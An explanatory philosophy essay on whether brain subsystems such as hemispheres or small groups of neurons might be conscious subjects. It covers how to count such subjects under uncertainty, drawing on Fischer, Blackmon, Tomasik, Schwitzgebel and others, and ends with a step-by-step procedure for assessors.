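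## Estimating whether a part has experiences, and how to count it

Nobody can ask a patch of brain tissue whether it is in pain, so we can only estimate how likely it is. Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, in *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, examine an argument that such parts could matter a great deal even if they probably feel nothing:

1. Some neural subsystems would be conscious if they worked in isolation.
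2. A subsystem that would be conscious in isolation is also conscious when it is part of a larger conscious system.
3. So some neural subsystems are conscious.

If the conclusion is true, your brain has experiences that you never notice and can't report.

The argument doesn't mention agency. A part could have goals without experiences, or the reverse, so showing that it is an agent doesn't establish either premise. At most, its agency is evidence that it works like an animal we already believe to be conscious.

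### What could support the premises

Separability matters somewhat to whether a part would be conscious in isolation, because a part that stops working when cut off won't be conscious then. But a length of colon keeps working in a dish, which hardly shows that it feels anything. Flexible choice of means and a self-model are better evidence, because the animals we are most confident are conscious have at least simple versions of both. Carl Shulman, whom Fischer and colleagues discuss, thinks human brains contain many subsystems at least as complex as an insect's brain, and there is some evidence that insects are conscious.

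We don't need such comparisons for a cerebral hemisphere because, as Roelofs points out, people who have lost one can tell us that they are conscious.

The case for the second premise, that parts keep their consciousness inside a larger whole, draws on the thought experiment in which China's citizens imitate a brain by radio. Ned Block published it in 1978 as an objection to functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Functionalism seems to imply that the whole nation would have a mind like yours. Anyone who accepts this must also accept that conscious minds can make up another conscious mind, because the citizens stay conscious while they imitate the brain.

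This shows only that a part *can* stay conscious within a conscious whole. A citizen with a radio has the same brain as before, but a piece of cortex may work quite differently when the rest of the brain stops sending it signals. Joining a part to its surroundings should make less difference if its boundary is well sealed, because the surroundings then have less effect on what happens inside it.

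Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *Counting subjects*, discuss a more careful principle, that if something is sufficient for conscious experience, so is anything with exactly the same intrinsic make-up. Schechter's case for two thinkers in a split-brain patient fits this principle. The patient minus the left hemisphere is physically just like someone who has had the left hemisphere removed, and we know that such people are conscious. But Gottlieb and Fischer, like Schechter, warn that this doesn't establish that there are two subjects, because the two halves may interact so closely that together they support only one.

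### Small credences and large numbers

Suppose we give each premise a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.2. Suppose we also give 0.2 to the claim that, if both premises are true, the whole brain divides into conscious subsystems of about 10,000 neurons each, which is more than some adult insects have. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it would contain about 8.6 million of these subsystems.

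The chance that all three claims are true is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Fischer and colleagues assume for simplicity that the subsystems don't overlap, and that the brain contains just one subject if any of the claims is false. The expected number of subjects is then

0.008 × 8,600,000 + 0.992 × 1 ≈ 68,801

With credences of 0.05, the chance that all three claims are true is 0.000125, and the expected number is about 1,076.

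Neither figure is a number of subjects that we should actually expect to find. With credences of 0.2, there is a 99.2% chance that the brain contains one subject and a 0.8% chance that it contains 8.6 million. The average depends almost entirely on the unlikely case, so it changes enormously with the credences and the assumed size:

| Credence in each claim | 10,000 neurons each | 1 million each | 100 million each |
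|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68,801 | 689 | 7.9 |
| 0.05 | 1,076 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

If we lower each credence to 0.005, the expected number of subjects for subsystems of 10,000 neurons falls to about 2. Few people can tell whether their credence in a philosophical claim is 0.05 or 0.005, but choosing one over the other changes the expected number by more than a thousand.

The table keeps the credences fixed as the group size changes, which is hard to justify. Someone who gives 0.2 to the claim about groups of 10,000 neurons should presumably give less to the same claim about groups of 1,000. But there are ten times as many of the smaller groups, so if the credence falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the expected number is still about 68,801. The expected number falls only if the credence drops faster than the size does, and we have little idea how fast it should drop.

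These numbers also count subjects and don't measure their welfare. A conscious subsystem might never feel good or bad. If it does, it might not feel bad when the person does. If we assign a probability of 0.2 to the subsystems having valenced experiences, and another 0.2 to those experiences matching the person's, the expected number of subsystems that suffer when the person suffers drops from 68,800 to 2,752. If we have no idea how our actions affect the subsystems, their possible gains and losses cancel out in expectation.

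This argument applies to animals as well as humans, though some people have used it to give humans more weight relative to animals. A chicken has about 220 million neurons, so with credences of 0.2 it contains about 177 expected subjects, and the human figure is 389 times as large. If a theory implies that 10,000 neurons inside a skull are conscious, it will also tend to imply that very small animals are conscious. About 1.5 to 2.5 million mites live on the average human body, and anyone who takes the subsystems seriously should probably take the mites seriously too.

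### Do theories of consciousness apply to parts?

St. Jules argued in 2020 that several leading theories imply that many subsystems would be conscious in isolation. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many other processes, which can then use it for speech, memory or planning. A subsystem might similarly broadcast information to its own smaller parts. Unless reaching the whole brain is special, this local broadcasting should be enough for consciousness.

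Fischer, St. Jules and colleagues object that many scientists use such theories only to find out what happens in a brain when people report being conscious. A theory can predict these reports well without explaining what consciousness is, and it then gives us no reason to attribute consciousness to things that can't report. For example, some theories associate consciousness with recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to earlier stages. An electron influences other particles, which influence it in return, but nobody should conclude from this theory alone that electrons are conscious. Some researchers do intend their theories to explain what consciousness is, but Fischer and colleagues think those bolder claims deserve much lower credences because they go well beyond the evidence from reports.

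St. Jules's point still holds in a weaker form. We can ask people about global broadcasts but not about local ones, since a subsystem with no connection to speech could not report an experience even if it had one. Fischer and colleagues allow that this may affect only what we can check, not what is conscious. Their objection therefore removes some support for the claim that subsystems would be conscious, but does not show that the claim is false.

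They also object that a large number of neurons isn't enough to make something conscious. A fruit fly has about 200,000 neurons, and a human brain has more than 400,000 times as many. Even if flies are conscious, it doesn't follow that the human brain contains hundreds of thousands of conscious subsystems. On standard versions of functionalism, a state is conscious only if it has the right relations to the senses, behaviour and other mental states. Natural selection shaped a fly's brain to keep a fly alive, but it shaped each part of a human brain to contribute to what the whole person does, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if one of those parts had the same organisation as a fly's brain.

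Consciousness may also require functions such as selective attention, which a brain is unlikely to carry out thousands of times at once. The extra neurons in a larger brain probably sharpen its senses and let it make finer distinctions, rather than adding more conscious subjects.

This is the better of the two objections, because it gives a positive reason to doubt that small groups of neurons are conscious. It has much less force against a hemisphere, which can support speech, plans and a whole person's life. So the first premise is most secure for the largest parts of the brain, whereas the huge totals come from the smallest. Suppose we are sure that each hemisphere would be conscious alone, and give a credence of 0.2 to the claim that both are also subjects within an intact brain. If we count the whole person as well, the expected number of subjects is

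0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

St. Jules replies to Roelofs that one or two extra subjects per brain would make little difference to comparisons between species.

Many small subjects could also change how we compare one person's pains. If thousands of subsystems feel the pain of a stubbed toe but only the whole person can grieve for a friend, the toe might matter more than the grief. Fischer and colleagues find such results counterintuitive, though perhaps unavoidable if the conclusion is true. They recommend not acting on it for now, because their credences are low and new arguments could easily change them. Someone could equally propose that smaller brains suffer more intensely because they have fewer ways to control their feelings.

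### Can one conscious system be part of another?

Some theories rule out conscious systems within conscious systems. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, scores a system by how much its causal structure would change if it were cut where that change is smallest. Among overlapping systems, only the one with the highest score is conscious. Suppose a region of cortex would score 3 by itself and belongs to a larger system that scores 5. Under this theory, the region would be conscious in isolation but isn't conscious in the brain, so the second premise is false.

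In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, Blackmon (2021) objects that this exclusion rule makes consciousness depend on what lies outside the system, so a system could stop being conscious without changing internally. An exact copy of the region could be connected to simple devices that send it the same signals at the same moments as the brain sends to the original. The same things would happen inside both, but under the rule the copy would be conscious and the original wouldn't, because only the original is part of a system with a higher score.

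A functionalist could accept that whether a region has experiences depends partly on its surroundings. The original region helps to guide a body and its copy doesn't, and that difference in function might matter. Blackmon's objection is much stronger against a rule that only compares scores, since it is hard to see why a higher score elsewhere should end an experience.

Blackmon therefore allows conscious systems to overlap, and cites as support the Wada test, in which doctors put each hemisphere to sleep in turn before brain surgery. One patient remembered looking at an object while the left hemisphere was asleep and feeling that its name was on the tip of the tongue, where every other word seemed to be too. Blackmon argues that the hemisphere that noticed this loss was probably already conscious before the other was put to sleep, because noticing the loss of an ability seems to require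 having experienced it earlier.

A defender of the exclusion rule can say that the patient's consciousness shrank into the hemisphere that was still awake. Blackmon replies that this hemisphere would then either have false memories or remember what it was like to be a different system. But the second option doesn't seem so strange. A committee that loses its treasurer can learn from its minutes that it used to have one, and this doesn't mean that the remaining members were already a separate committee.

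### Counting the same pain twice

If conscious systems can overlap, we may count the same pain many times. Suppose a region has 10,001 neurons, and any 10,000 of them would be enough for a mild pain. Leaving out each neuron in turn gives 10,001 overlapping groups that might be in pain, as well as the whole region. If we add up all their pains, one spare neuron makes the total more than 10,000 times as bad as one mild pain.

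Roelofs argues that many overlapping minds are no more problematic than many overlapping physical objects. A cloud without one of its droplets also seems to be a cloud, and this doesn't worry anyone. But people who want to reduce suffering may have to count minds, which we rarely have to do with clouds.

Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, considers several ways to do this and finds problems with each:

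- *Count only the smallest minds, or only the largest.* In Block's example, this leaves out either the nation's mind or the citizens' minds.
- *Count every possible group.* Just 30 neurons form more than a billion groups, and some groups would combine half of your brain with half of a stranger's.
- *Count only connected groups.* This still counts your body once by itself and again with a cubic centimetre of air in front of your forehead.
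- *Describe the processing that each kind of experience requires, and count the smallest systems that fit.* This removes the air, but we would need a very large number of descriptions and might still leave out unfamiliar minds. It also doesn't help with the spare neuron, since each group of 10,000 fits equally well.

For now, Tomasik uses a rougher method. He picks the levels of organisation that stand out, such as citizens and the nation, and then the fairly unified individuals at each level. He weights each individual by how sentient it seems and adds up the weights.

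St. Jules suggests some limits on overlap. One is to group systems that share more than a certain proportion of their parts and count each group once, which would make the region with the spare neuron a single subject. Another is to count at most two of the three systems when two parts make up a whole. Applying this to the two hemispheres and the whole brain lowers the expected number of subjects from 1.4 to 1.2. St. Jules thinks choosing between such rules is partly an ethical question, so more neuroscience alone won't settle it.

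We also have to decide how to count an experience that two subjects share. *When Counting Conscious Subjects* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2025) mentions the Hogan twins, who have overlapping brains and can report each other's sensory experiences. Suppose a doctor pricks one twin's finger and both twins feel it. Even if there is only one pain, in tissue they share, the doctor seems to have hurt two people. We wouldn't say the same of two groups of neurons that differ by one cell. The twins have different personalities and many thoughts they don't share, so there is far more reason to count them separately.

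A system may not always have an exact number of subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a system with two clusters of processes, one of three and one of four. It sends some information to all seven processes, some to only one cluster, and some to just one process in each cluster. They doubt that we must be able to say whether this is one subject or two. Integrated information theory always gives a whole number, but only by drawing implausibly sharp lines, so a tiny difference in structure can greatly change the number of subjects.

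### Adding up interpretations

Sometimes we know how a part works and still can't agree on whether to call its state a frustrated goal. Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering suggests that we needn't pick one interpretation. We can assign a value to each and weight it by how plausibly it applies:

value(P) = Σ value(Cᵢ) × plausibility(P, Cᵢ)

P is a physical process, each Cᵢ is a concept that might apply to it, and the plausibilities add up to 1. We can try this with the output neuron that loses a vote about what to do. The numbers are invented:

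| Interpretation | Value | Plausibility | Value × plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted its action chosen and failed | −100 | 0.001 | −0.1 |
| It wanted to report accurately and succeeded | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| It had no goals | 0 | 0.989 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.09 |

Under this method, a simple system could matter a little. Tomasik applies it to killing an enemy in a video game. Seriously frustrating an agent's goals might have a value of −100, but the enemy is so simple that it barely counts as having goals, so the total is close to zero.

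The weights are subjective, as Tomasik admits, and this is the main weakness. If another assessor gives a weight of 0.01 to the neuron's frustrated goal and 0.98 to its having no goals, the total becomes −0.99, which is 11 times as bad. The two assessors might agree about every connection in the network, so no experiment on it would show which of them is right.

Requiring plausibilities to add up to 1 causes another problem when more than one interpretation can be true at once. Someone who stubs a toe is in pain and is made of carbon-based molecules. If we list these two descriptions and give them equal weight, pain gets ½. If we add "weighs more than a kilogram", pain gets ⅓, although nothing about the person has changed. We can avoid this by listing only interpretations that exclude one another, as in the table.

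These weights also differ from credences. A credence of 0.01 that a neuron has a goal means it probably has none, and better evidence might settle the question. A plausibility of 0.01 means the neuron fits our concept of having a goal very slightly, just as a boulder on a beach is very slightly a table. More facts about the neuron could change the plausibility, but they needn't bring it to 0 or 1.

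### What to do first

The order in which an assessor uses these tools matters, because a large multiplier can swamp everything else if it comes in too early.

1. Fix the part's boundary and the level of detail, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Look for evidence that the part would be conscious alone. The testimony of people with one hemisphere is much better evidence than a comparison of neuron counts.
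3. Find out how the part's activity changes when it is connected to the rest. If it changes a great deal, evidence from isolation says little about the connected part. Someone who accepts an exclusion rule should also check whether a larger system takes priority.
4. Decide how to treat overlapping candidates before multiplying by their number.
5. Calculate the expected number of subjects with several sets of credences and sizes, and report the whole range. Estimate separately whether the subjects feel good or bad, since a theory of welfare may need that too.
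6. Use Tomasik's weighted sum only for disagreements that remain once the facts about the part are clear. Don't use it to discount again for a doubt that the credences already cover. If an assessor gives a part a 10% chance of being conscious and then reduces its weight to a tenth for the same reason, the part ends up with 1% of full weight instead of 10%.
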